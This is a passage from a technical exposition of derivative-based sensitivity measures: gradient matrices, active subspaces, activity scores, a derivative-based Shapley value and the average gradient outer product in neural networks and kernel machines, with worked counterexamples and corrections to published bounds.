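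The bounds can also rank inputs in the wrong order when every input is uniformly distributed. On the Hartmann function, a standard test with six inputs, they correctly rank the least important input last but rank the most important one fourth. Strong interactions between inputs can cause worse ranking errors.

An estimated bound is only as reliable as the estimates of $\nu$ and $D$ used to compute it, so if an input's bound is just below the threshold, the analyst should sample more points before discarding that input.

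Inputs with large bounds need a different method, such as estimating their total indices by redrawing. In the Mascaret study, five of the 37 inputs remained after screening with the bounds. With 1,000 points, redrawing five inputs takes 6,000 model runs, compared with 38,000 for all 37. Computing the gradients for screening adds the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000 more runs if reverse mode is available.

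## What do the products of different inputs' derivatives add?

The mean squared derivative treats each input separately, so it cannot show whether two inputs push the output the same way at the same points. With independent inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, and $u_i = x_i - 1/2$ as before, these three functions all have $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1$:

$$x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_1 - x_2, \qquad \sqrt3\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$$

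But they respond differently if both inputs rise by the same small amount. The first function rises twice as much as it would if only one input rose, the second doesn't change, and the third rises or falls depending on the starting point.

The missing information is in the products of different slopes. The gradient matrix collects them all:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{T}\big], \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

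Its diagonal entries are the $\nu$ values. An entry off the diagonal is positive if the two slopes mostly have the same sign, negative if they mostly have opposite signs, and near zero if there is no consistent pattern. For the three functions above, the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

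An analyst who has already computed gradients for $\nu$ can estimate $C$ with some extra multiplication and no further model runs. The matrix has 36 distinct entries for eight inputs, but 382 million for the 27,648 inputs of a 96-by-96-pixel colour image, which makes storage a problem.

### Directions instead of inputs

Suppose all the inputs move at once, in proportions given by a vector $w$ of length 1. The slope of the output in that direction is $w^T\nabla f$, and its mean square is $w^TCw$. The mean squared slope is largest along the first eigenvector of $C$. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount of stretching.) Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector.

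For $x_1 + x_2$, the first eigenvector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 2. The second is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0, so raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the output. Neither input can be dropped, but the model is a function of one variable, their sum, and separate scores for each input could not show this.

In the running example, $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, the matrix is

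$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 8 and 3 and eigenvectors $(1,2)/\sqrt5$ and $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$. The output responds most strongly, on average, when $x_2$ moves twice as far as $x_1$. The second eigenvalue is not small, however, so this model needs both directions.

If the first $n$ eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, engineers call the space spanned by the first $n$ eigenvectors the active subspace. They can approximate the model by a function of $n$ weighted sums of the inputs, which is much easier to plot, optimise or replace with a surrogate. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, recommend choosing $n$ at the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues are close, a small sampling error in $C$ can rotate their eigenvectors substantially.

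Slides by Kucherenko, Yatsyshin and Shah, in *Comparison of Active Subspaces and Global Sensitivity Measures*, show what happens when the influential directions do not line up with the inputs. They used the Ishigami function,

$$f = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1,$$

in which $\nu$ is 305 for the first input and 967 for the second, after rescaling to the unit cube. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives both inputs a score of 635, so $\nu$ no longer separates them, while the eigenvectors still recover the original directions. The slides state that the eigenvalues are exactly the same after rotation. This is true if the input distribution rotates with the model, or looks the same from every angle, as independent standard normal inputs do. It is only approximately true for uniform inputs, because a rotated square covers different points. Even the score of the third input,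 whose axis did not move, fell from 434 to 411.

The eigenvectors also depend on the units of the inputs, so an analyst has to put the inputs on comparable scales before decomposing $C$. Units are easier to handle for $\nu$, which the analyst can multiply by a variance or a Poincaré constant afterwards.

### Activity scores

A direction can be hard to explain to someone who works with the original inputs. Constantine and Diaz imagine a climate scientist who learns that three parts cloud parameter plus two parts radiation parameter is an important combination. To get back to one number per input, they proposed the activity score,

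$$\alpha_i(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j\, w_{ij}^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the $i$-th component of the $j$-th eigenvector. An input scores highly if it has a large part in directions with large eigenvalues.

In the running example, keeping one direction gives scores of $8\cdot\tfrac15 = 1.6$ for $x_1$ and $8\cdot\tfrac45 = 6.4$ for $x_2$. The second direction adds $3\cdot\tfrac45 = 2.4$ and $3\cdot\tfrac15 = 0.6$, which brings the totals to 4 and 7, the $\nu$ values. Keeping every direction always gives the $\nu$ values, because the full sums are the diagonal entries of $C$. Every term is positive or zero, so $\alpha_i(n)$ never exceeds $\nu_i$.

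Constantine and Diaz tested the scores on two engineering formulas, one for the cycle time of a piston, with seven inputs, and one for the midpoint voltage of a circuit, with six. They rescaled the inputs to the interval from −1 to 1 and kept one direction for each formula, because the largest eigenvalue gap came after the first eigenvalue. The table shows the four most important inputs of each formula.

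| Model | Input | Total index | $\nu$ | Activity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston | Surface area | 0.599 | 0.0449 | 0.0437 |
| | Initial gas volume | 0.353 | 0.0265 | 0.0231 |
| | Spring coefficient | 0.067 | 0.0040 | 0.0007 |
| | Piston weight | 0.051 | 0.0032 | 0.0018 |
| Circuit | Resistance b1 | 0.500 | 2.456 | 2.378 |
| | Resistance b2 | 0.412 | 1.704 | 1.619 |
| | Resistance f | 0.074 | 0.290 | 0.262 |
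| | Resistance c1 | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.075 |

Constantine and Diaz conclude that the different measures rank the inputs consistently in both models. That is right for the circuit, whose output is nearly a linear function of the first active variable. In the piston model, the activity score computed from one direction ranks piston weight above the spring coefficient, while $\nu$ and the total index reverse that order. This score omits more than 80 per cent of the spring coefficient's $\nu$. They do mention that the two inputs swap places when a second direction is included.

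A truncated score can also miss an important input completely. They give the example $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ on the square from −1 to 1, where both inputs have $\nu = 1/3$ and each accounts for half the variance. With one direction, the activity scores are 1/3 and 0, but they could equally be 0 and 1/3 because the two eigenvalues are equal and every direction is an eigenvector. Truncated scores are therefore reliable only where there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues kept and those dropped.

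For ranking or screening single inputs, there seems to be little reason to prefer the activity score to $\nu$, which needs the same gradients and no eigenvectors. Constantine and Diaz do not present the score as better. The first eigenvector is more useful, since the signs of its components show which inputs move the output in the same direction. In the piston model, the component is −0.79 for surface area and 0.58 for initial gas volume, so the two move the cycle time in opposite directions. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) replaces the activity score's derivatives with finite differences, which makes the ranking steadier when the output is noisy.

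### The constant in the variance bound

Since $\nu_i$ limits the total Sobol' index, so does the activity score, once we allow for the directions left out. They can add at most $\lambda_{n+1}$ to the score. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, Constantine and Diaz print

$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\alpha_i(n)+\lambda_{n+1}}{4\pi^2D},$$

and Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, repeat it. The constant is wrong, as the function $f = x_1$ shows. It has $\nu_1 = 1$, $D = 1/3$ and a total index of 1, but the printed bound is only 0.076.

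The Poincaré constant of a uniform input is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$, which is $4/\pi^2$ on an interval of length 2. The correct bound is therefore

$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{4\,\big(\alpha_i(n)+\lambda_{n+1}\big)}{\pi^2D},$$

sixteen times the printed one. For $f = x_1$ it gives 1.22, the usual 22 per cent overestimate for a linear effect. The error comes from changing the interval. Write $x = 2t-1$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to $t$ is twice the slope with respect to $x$, so its mean square is four times as large. Constantine and Diaz divided by this 4 where they should have multiplied.

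Duan and Ökten also give a version for other distributions, based on Lamboni and colleagues' general formula. For the interval from −1 to 1, it gives a constant of 4, which is valid but loose, but they repeat a constant of 0.025.

The corrected bound is never tighter than the ordinary one, because $\alpha_i(n)+\lambda_{n+1}$ is at least $\nu_i$. In the running example, the corrected bound for $x_1$ is 0.70 with one direction, while the ordinary bound, which uses $\nu_1$, is 0.61.

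### When the average describes few places

The matrix $C$ is an average over the whole input distribution, so its eigenvectors may match the model's behavior at few of the points averaged. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, measured how often this happens by dividing the input space into small regions and repeating the analysis in each. Their activity scores use all the eigenvectors, so they equal the $\nu$ values and the findings apply directly to $\nu$.

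One of their examples is $e^{0.7x_1^2x_2 + 0.3x_2}$ on the unit square. Over the whole square, $x_1$'s score is 94 per cent of $x_2$'s. But in 2,187 of 10,000 small squares, mostly near the upper right corner, $x_1$ scores higher.

Zou and Lewis's main example is a Lotka–Volterra model in which two types of tumour cell, S and R, compete. Each type has a growth rate, a carrying capacity (the largest volume it can sustain) and an interaction strength, and the output is the total tumour volume summed over eight weeks. They cut each input's range into eight parts, which gave 262,144 regions, and found 306 of the 720 possible rankings of the six inputs. The global ranking was the 53rd most common and held in 1,526 regions, or 0.6 per cent. The growth rate of type S came first in the global ranking but last in five of the ten most common local rankings.

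These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two rankings count as different even if they only swap two inputs that hardly matter. Zou and Lewis also drew only ten points in each region, so sampling noise probably explains some of the variety in the rankings from total Sobol' indices, which included all 720 possible orders.

The growth rate ranks high by $\nu$ for a different reason. Its total Sobol' index is only the fourth highest, at 0.15, while the carrying capacity of type S has the highest, at 0.47. Zou and Lewis trace the growth rate's high $\nu$ to a small part of the input space where growth is slow and the output is very sensitive to the growth rate. Squaring the slopes gives this region a large weight in the average.

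They also checked whether using the wrong ranking makes the fit worse. For each region they generated artificial data, then fitted the model by adjusting only its few highest-ranked inputs and fixing the others at the centre of their ranges. When they adjusted one or two inputs, choosing them by the local ranking usually gave the better fit. With three or more, the two rankings gave about equally good fits.

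The directions were worse affected than the rankings. In a region near the middle of the space, a surrogate built on one locally chosen direction was more accurate than one built on five global directions, although it had only three coefficients to estimate instead of 56. It is therefore worth splitting the sampled gradients by region and recomputing $C$ for each region before relying on a global direction. This needs no new model runs if the sample is large enough.

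### A Shapley value made from derivatives

Duan and Ökten use the off-diagonal entries differently. They start from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount by which the earnings rise when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join.

Here the members are inputs, and the worth of a group is the sum of its $\nu$ values plus $|C_{ij}|$ for every pair in the group. When $x_i$ joins, the worth rises by $\nu_i$ and by $|C_{ij}|$ for each input $x_j$ already present. In a random order, $x_j$ comes before $x_i$ half the time, so the Shapley value is

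$$\phi_i = \nu_i + \frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]\right|.$$

Shapley values usually require the worth of all $2^d$ possible groups of inputs. Duan and Ökten describe the computation of theirs as linear in the number of inputs, because the score of one input needs $d$ averages. As they also note, scoring all the inputs takes $d + d(d-1)/2$ averages, but the difference hardly matters in practice because all the averages use the same gradients. Their formula needs less computation because it defines a group's worth as a sum over single inputs and pairs. It therefore doesn't speed up the computation of the Shapley values that other methods use, such as SHAP, with which Duan and Ökten compared it on trained models.

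They applied it to a model of Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The output is the basic reproduction number, the number of new cases that each case causes:

$$R_0 = \frac{1}{\gamma_1+\psi}\left(\beta_1 + \frac{\beta_2\rho_1\gamma_1}{\omega} + \frac{\beta_3\psi}{\gamma_2}\right)$$

All eight inputs are uniformly distributed over ranges estimated from data. Three of them, $\beta_2$, $\rho_1$ and $\omega$, had much larger shares of the total under $\phi$ than under activity scores. Duan and Ökten explain that $\phi$ takes second-order interactions into account, and later say it does so "via mixed partial derivatives".

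Two examples contradict this explanation. The function $x_1 + x_2$ has no interaction, but the product of its slopes averages 1, so each $\phi$ is 1.5 instead of 1. The function $u_1u_2$ consists entirely of an interaction, but its slopes are $u_2$ and $u_1$, whose product averages zero, so $\phi_i = \nu_i$. In the running example, the off-diagonal entry is 2 whether the coefficient of $u_1u_2$ is 6 or 600. $C$ contains only products of first derivatives, whereas a mixed partial derivative is the rate at which the slope in one input changes with another input. The mean squared mixed derivative from the previous section does measure interaction.

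The added term instead rewards inputs that have a consistent trend, if other inputs have one too. For a linear model with slopes $b_1,\dots,b_d$, the formula becomes

$$\phi_i = \tfrac12|b_i|\big(|b_i| + \textstyle\sum_j |b_j|\big).$$

This lies between a squared slope and an absolute one, so it narrows the gap between strong and weak inputs, much as $\mu^*$ does compared with $\nu$.

That seems enough to explain much of the Ebola result. A linear approximation of $R_0$ at the centre of the Liberian ranges, with each input scaled by its range, gives $\beta_2$, $\rho_1$ and $\omega$ shares of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent in the total of the $\nu$ values. Under $\phi$ these shares rise to 3.2, 2.2 and 1.8 per cent, even though a linear model has no interactions. The three inputs do interact in the real model, since they multiply and divide one another, but their larger shares under $\phi$ are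 not evidence of it.

The narrower gaps also affect which inputs pass a threshold. In an HIV model with 27 inputs, the death rate of actively infected cells accounted for less than 5 per cent of the total by activity score but more than 5 per cent by $\phi$. Duan and Ökten note that an analyst who freezes inputs below 5 per cent would freeze this one under the activity score but let it vary under $\phi$. A cut-off chosen for one score should not be reused for another.

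### The same matrix inside neural networks

Machine-learning researchers call $C$ the average gradient outer product (AGOP) and usually average over the training data. It attracted attention when Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues found that it resembles the weights a network learns (*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, 2022).

The first layer of a network multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix $W$, so it turns a small change $v$ in the inputs into $Wv$. The squared length of $Wv$ is $v^TW^TWv$, so $W^TW$ determines how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that after training, $W^TW$ is proportional to the AGOP, meaning that the layer most strongly amplifies the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. They named this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated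 guess about the form of an answer) and proposed the same for every later layer, with derivatives taken with respect to that layer's inputs.

Some resemblance is unavoidable. If $f(x) = g(Wx)$, the chain rule gives

$$C = W^T G\, W,$$

where $G$ is the gradient matrix of the later layers, $g$. The ansatz is therefore really a statement about $G$. If the later layers are equally sensitive in all directions, $G$ is proportional to the identity matrix and the ansatz holds exactly.

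Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They started the first layer's weights near zero to reduce the influence of their random initial values. The median correlation between $W^TW$ and the AGOP was above 0.85. In the first layers of networks trained on four questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, the correlation was 0.97 or higher.

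They also used the diagonal of the AGOP, the $\nu$ value of each pixel, to explain a network that detects lipstick. The network was 90.8 per cent accurate, but the high values were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced the accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eye region, where the values were high, reduced it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. This is good evidence for the diagonal as an explanation, because the test made large changes to the images, not small ones.

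The ansatz does not hold for all networks, and its exact form varies. Later work usually states that $W^TW$ is proportional to a power of the AGOP. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the power is $1/L$ for networks of $L$ linear layers that start with balanced weights. For two layers, balance makes $G$ equal to $WW^T$, so $C = W^TWW^TW = (W^TW)^2$, and $W^TW$ is the square root of $C$. They also found networks with non-linear activations that fit the training data arbitrarily closely and still violate the ansatz.

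Researchers have offered two explanations of why it works so often. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, attribute the match to the way gradient descent changes the weights. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, look only at the end of training. With weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the gradient of the total loss must be zero once training has converged. Multiplying that condition by $W^T$ gives an exact formula for the first layer,

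$$W^TW = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\nabla_x \ell_k\big)\, x_k^T,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss on the $k$-th of $n$ training examples $x_k$, and similar formulas hold for later layers. In networks trained on two standard image datasets, this matrix generally matched the weights more closely than the AGOP did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which the AGOP is almost uncorrelated with $W^TW$. The AGOP therefore looks like a good approximation to what networks learn, and probably not the underlying law.

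### Learning with the gradient matrix

Whatever the status of the ansatz, the AGOP can improve models that have no layers at all. A kernel machine predicts the outcome at a new point from its similarity to the training points, and an ordinary one gives every input the same weight when it measures distance. The recursive feature machine of Radhakrishnan and colleagues learns the weights:

1. Start with $M$ equal to the identity matrix.
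2. Fit a kernel machine that measures the squared distance between $x$ and $z$ as $(x-z)^TM(x-z)$.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model and use it as the new $M$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

If the true function is $x_1 + x_2$ and the first fit is good, $M$ becomes close to the matrix of ones. The squared distance between two points is then approximately the squared difference between their sums, so the model treats points with the same sum as nearly the same point. This leaves the model less to learn, so the next fit can be better. Using only the diagonal of $C$ would leave $M$ as the identity, and the next fit would be no better.

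On the 121 tabular tasks, the method averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 for the same kernel without learned weights, 82.0 for random forests and 79.4 for neural networks. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their own matrix, they got nearly the same accuracy, 85.2 per cent against 85.1 on 120 of the datasets. Recursive feature machines also reproduce grokking, in which accuracy on new data improves abruptly long after the model has fitted its training data. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) shows this for arithmetic with remainders.

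*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that reusing the same data in each round does not make errors in $M$ build up in the linear version of the method, when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With $n$ samples and $d$ inputs, the error in $M$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in every round, so halving it takes four times as much data.

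*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a newer version for tabular data, also reports the diagonal of the AGOP as an importance score for each column. It first splits a large dataset at the median along the first eigenvector of the AGOP, and then trains a recursive feature machine on each part. In one artificial example, the outcome depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. In a single global score, all seven inputs appear relevant. xRFM splits on $x_0$ first and then finds the right three inputs on each side, which deals with the kind of disagreement that Zou and Lewis described.

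Beaglehole and colleagues' software had the lowest overall error on 100 regression datasets from the TALENT benchmark, ahead of 31 other methods. For each dataset, the software tries both the full matrix, which includes the products of different inputs' derivatives, and the diagonal alone, which omits them, and chooses between the two. Beaglehole and colleagues include the diagonal option because each column of a table often has its own meaning, which mixing the columns would blur.

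### Directions inside language models

The inputs can also be a language model's activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) gave a model prompts labelled by whether a concept, such as a false statement, was present, and trained a recursive feature machine on each layer's activations to predict the label. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so the scores on the diagonal would be of little use. Instead, the first eigenvectors of the AGOP, which are the directions in which the predictor changes most, serve as representations of the concept.

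A detector that combined the directions from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified false statements in the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that judged the text directly, was 65.2 per cent accurate. Most of that advantage comes from access to the activations and labelled examples, because a detector that combined linear regressions over the same layers reached 92.9 per cent. On two smaller benchmarks, the difference between using the directions and using the regressions was within the margin of error.

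Adding a concept's direction to the activations while the model generates text can also steer the output, for example towards Shakespearean English. The matrix $C$ is the same for a direction and its opposite, so labels are needed to tell which of the two strengthens the concept.

### A test on image classifiers

Images with a known answer allow a more direct test of the diagonal. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, trained a small network on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which a shape of four pixels determines the correct class. A good explanation should highlight those four pixels. The study compared three kinds of map:

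- The global map is the diagonal of the AGOP, the same for every image.
- The weighted map multiplies the size of each pixel's slope in the current image by the square root of its value in the global map, after scaling the map so that its largest value is 1.
- Integrated gradients, an established method, averages the slopes along a straight path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies by the change in each pixel.

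The scores in the table are the area the highlighted and correct regions share, divided by the area they cover together. A perfect map scores 1. The last row is for a larger network that had to decide whether metal or rubber objects were more common in realistic scenes.

| Task | Random map | Integrated gradients | Global map | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added to the background | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.235 | 0.314 |
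| Shape multiplied by the background | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.337 | 0.204 |
| Shape moves and turns | 0.061 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Realistic scenes | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.149 | 0.129 |

The global map worked well when the shape stayed in the same place. In the multiplied images, the slope at a signal pixel depends on the random background, but averaging over many images evened this out. When the shape moved, every pixel mattered in some images, and the global map was little better than a random one. Any global score for images has this limit because it assigns importance to positions, not objects.

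Katakam concludes that the main findings carry over to the realistic scenes, where the global and weighted maps scored 37 and 18 per cent higher than integrated gradients. But integrated gradients scored below a random map, the weighted map equalled it, and the global map scored only slightly above it. SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of one image, scored highest, at 0.179. The brightest pixel of the global map missed the objects in all 500 test images, whereas a random pixel hits one about 16 per cent of the time.

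In a fifth test, the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, so no single pixel was informative. No method's overlap score exceeded 0.01, which Katakam attributes to slopes that cancel on average. But the AGOP's diagonal averages squared slopes, which cannot cancel. The brightest pixel of the global map fell on the shape in half the images, compared with 5 per cent for a random map. The diagonal could therefore partly locate the relevant pixels, but could not show that they act in combination.

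## How do strong interactions between inputs mislead the scores?

A large $\nu_i$ shows that the output responds to $x_i$, but it doesn't show whether $x_i$ acts alone or only together with other inputs. Take three functions of two independent inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, with $u_i = x_i - 1/2$:

| Function | $\nu_1$ | Standard deviation of the slope in $x_1$ | First-order index of $x_1$ | Total index of $x_1$ |
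|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1 + u_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{12}\,u_1u_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\sqrt3\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values for $x_2$ are the same. The sum has no interaction and the product consists entirely of interaction, yet both give $\nu = (1, 1)$. This matters to an analyst who can measure only one input more precisely. Learning $x_1$ removes half the output variance on average in the sum but none in the product, because there the sign and size of its effect depend on $x_2$.

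The standard deviation of the slopes separates the sum from the product, but neither it nor any other summary of the slopes can separate the product from the sum of squares, which, like the sum, has no interaction. The gradient of the product is $(\sqrt{12}\,u_2, \sqrt{12}\,u_1)$ and that of the sum of squares is $(\sqrt{12}\,u_1, \sqrt{12}\,u_2)$. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same distribution, so do the two gradients. The two functions therefore have the same $\mu^*$, $\nu$, α-curves and gradient matrix.

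The functions differ in where each slope occurs, so it helps to keep the sampled points along with the slopes. If we plot the slope in $x_1$ against $x_1$, the squares give a straight line and the product gives a cloud of points. The product gives a straight line if we plot the same slope against $x_2$ instead.

### A small interaction that reverses the picture

In these examples $\nu$ hides the interaction, but for the sum and the product it still gives the correct total variance due to each input, $\nu_i/12$. Sobol’ and Kucherenko constructed a function for which the ranking itself is misleading:

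$$f = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 + 50\,u_1u_2^5$$

All the terms average to zero over each of their inputs, so their variances add up. Each of the first four has variance 1/12. The mean of $u^{10}$ is 1/11,264, so the last term has variance

$$2500\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{11264} = 0.0185.$$

The total variance is $D = 0.352$. The total index is $(0.0833 + 0.0185)/D = 0.289$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $0.0833/D = 0.237$ for $x_3$ and $x_4$. All four inputs are about equally important, and the interaction accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance.

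The mean squared derivatives are

$$\nu_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[(1+50u_2^5)^2\big] = 1 + \tfrac{2500}{11264} = 1.22,$$

$$\nu_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(1+250u_1u_2^4)^2\big] = 1 + \tfrac{62500}{12\cdot 2304} = 3.26,$$

and $\nu_3 = \nu_4 = 1$. (The 2,304 comes from the mean of $u^8$, which is 1/2,304.) By $\nu$, $x_2$ is more important than the other three inputs put together.

The fifth power causes this because it is almost flat in the middle of the range of $x_2$ and steep near the edges. In the middle half of the range, the interaction adds at most 0.5 to the slope in $x_2$, but at the corners of the square it adds 7.8. The outermost tenths of the range together supply 87 per cent of what the interaction contributes to $\nu_2$. Because $f$ is linear in $x_1$, the interaction adds only 0.22 to $\nu_1$, which is exactly 12 times the interaction's variance. Its contribution to $\nu_2$ is 122 times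 that variance.

So the strength of the interaction doesn't cause the error. If we replace $50u_1u_2^5$ with $1.63u_1u_2$, which has the same variance, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both 1.22 and the ranking is correct. But the interaction does make the problem harder to notice. Averaged over the other inputs, the output is a straight line with slope 1 in each of the four inputs, so a plot of the main effects doesn't show the problem.

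### Scores that are less affected

Several alternative scores do better on this function. The upper bounds in the table are bounds on the total index, and the weighted bound uses Kucherenko and Song's factor $x_i(1-x_i)/2$.

| Input | Total index | $\nu$ | Upper bound from $\nu$ | Weighted upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 0.352 | 0.289 |
| $x_2$ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 0.939 | 0.383 |
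| $x_3$, $x_4$ | 0.237 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.237 |

The weight is close to zero near the ends of the range, where the fifth power is steep. This weighting removes most of the error and needs no further model runs.

The mean absolute derivative, $\mu^*$, also exaggerates less. It is 1.40 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$, whereas the square roots of their $\nu$ values are 1.81 and 1. Sobol’ and Kucherenko conclude that squaring the derivatives improves on $\mu^*$. Squaring is better for proving bounds, but it makes the comparison between inputs worse in their counterexample.

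Yue and Ökten tried activity scores on the same function. With two directions kept, the scores led to the same conclusions as $\nu$, as expected, since both come from the same derivatives. Yue and Ökten's global activity scores replace each derivative with the slope between the input's current value and a freshly drawn one. Over a long distance, this slope averages flat and steep stretches together, so the edges count for less. The global scores rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ and $x_4$, though they still rank $x_2$ above $x_1$. With all four directions kept, the exact global scores are 1.22, 1.58, 1 and 1.

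That improvement takes many more model runs, because Yue and Ökten's procedure needs $10d+1$ per point, or 41 here. The redraw formula needs five and estimates the total indices themselves, so there seems to be little reason to use the slower procedure for this function. Morris's elementary effects also take five runs per path. On a four-level grid with equally likely levels, their mean absolute values are 1.28, 1.09, 1 and 1, so they too rank the two interacting inputs first.

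### When the ranking is safe

Ranking inputs by $\nu$ gives the correct order if the ratio of $\nu_i$ to the total variance due to $x_i$ is the same for every input. This holds when the model is linear in each input and the inputs are uniform on ranges of equal length, however strong the interactions are. For example, in $u_1 + 2u_2 + 600u_1u_2$, almost all the variance comes from the interaction, but $\nu$ still ranks the inputs correctly.

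Kucherenko and Iooss, and also Kucherenko and Song, state that the first-order index equals the total index for a function that is linear in $x_i$. This holds only if the slope in $x_i$ doesn't depend on the other inputs. For example, $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$ is linear in $x_1$, but the first-order index of $x_1$ is 0.125 and its total index is 0.5.

Products are the other case that the literature mentions. If $f$ is a product of factors $\varphi_i(x_i)$, Sobol’ and Kucherenko show that

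$$\frac{\nu_i}{D_i^{\text{tot}}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi_i'^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(\varphi_i)}.$$

The ratio depends only on the shape of the factor for $x_i$, which is why $\nu$ ranks the inputs of the g-function correctly.

The ranking can therefore fail if the factors have different shapes. For the factor $x^m$, the ratio is $(m+1)^2(2m+1)/(2m-1)$, which is 12 for a straight line and 44 for a fifth power. Consider

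$$f = x_1\left(\tfrac12 + x_2^5\right).$$

The total indices are 0.73 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$, but $\nu_1$ is 0.51 and $\nu_2$ is 0.93. The less important input, $x_2$, therefore gets nearly twice the score of $x_1$. Kucherenko and Iooss write that $\nu$ "can give" the right ranking for product functions, but this example shows that it doesn't always do so.

An analyst can sometimes prove a ranking without knowing the form of the model. Sobol’ and Kucherenko showed that if the size of the slope in $x_i$ stays between $c$ and $C$ everywhere, then for uniform inputs

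$$\frac{c^2}{12D} \le S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C^2}{12D}.$$

The proof uses the redraw formula. When $x_i$ moves to a new value, the output changes by the distance moved times the slope at some point along the way, and half the mean squared distance is 1/12. So if the smallest absolute slope in one input, $c$, is larger than the largest absolute slope in another, the first input has the larger total index, whatever the interactions. This condition is hard to meet because $c$ is zero whenever the slope changes sign, and hard to check because a sample of points may miss both extremes.

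### Measuring the interaction directly

Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, the natural score for interaction is the mean squared cross-derivative, $\nu_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[(\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j)^2]$, which the earlier bound for pairs of inputs uses. It distinguishes the product at the start of this section, whose cross-derivative is $\sqrt{12}$ everywhere and so has $\nu_{12} = 12$, from the sum and the squares, which both have $\nu_{12} = 0$.

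Kucherenko and Iooss credit the measure to Friedman and Popescu (2008). In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu used it only to define an interaction, which exists when this average is above zero. Their models are sums of linear terms and yes-or-no rules, such as "$x_1$ is above 3 and $x_2$ is below 5", and these rules are flat except where they jump. To measure an interaction's strength, they computed the model's average output for each pair of values $(x_j, x_k)$, then the share of the variance in that average output that the separate averages for $x_j$ and $x_k$ cannot explain. This share is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product.

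Roustant, Fruth and colleagues (2014) proved that bound, $C_P(x_i)\,C_P(x_j)\,\nu_{ij}/D$, in *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening*. It limits the combined share of all the pieces that contain both $x_i$ and $x_j$, including $f_{ij}$ and those with further inputs.

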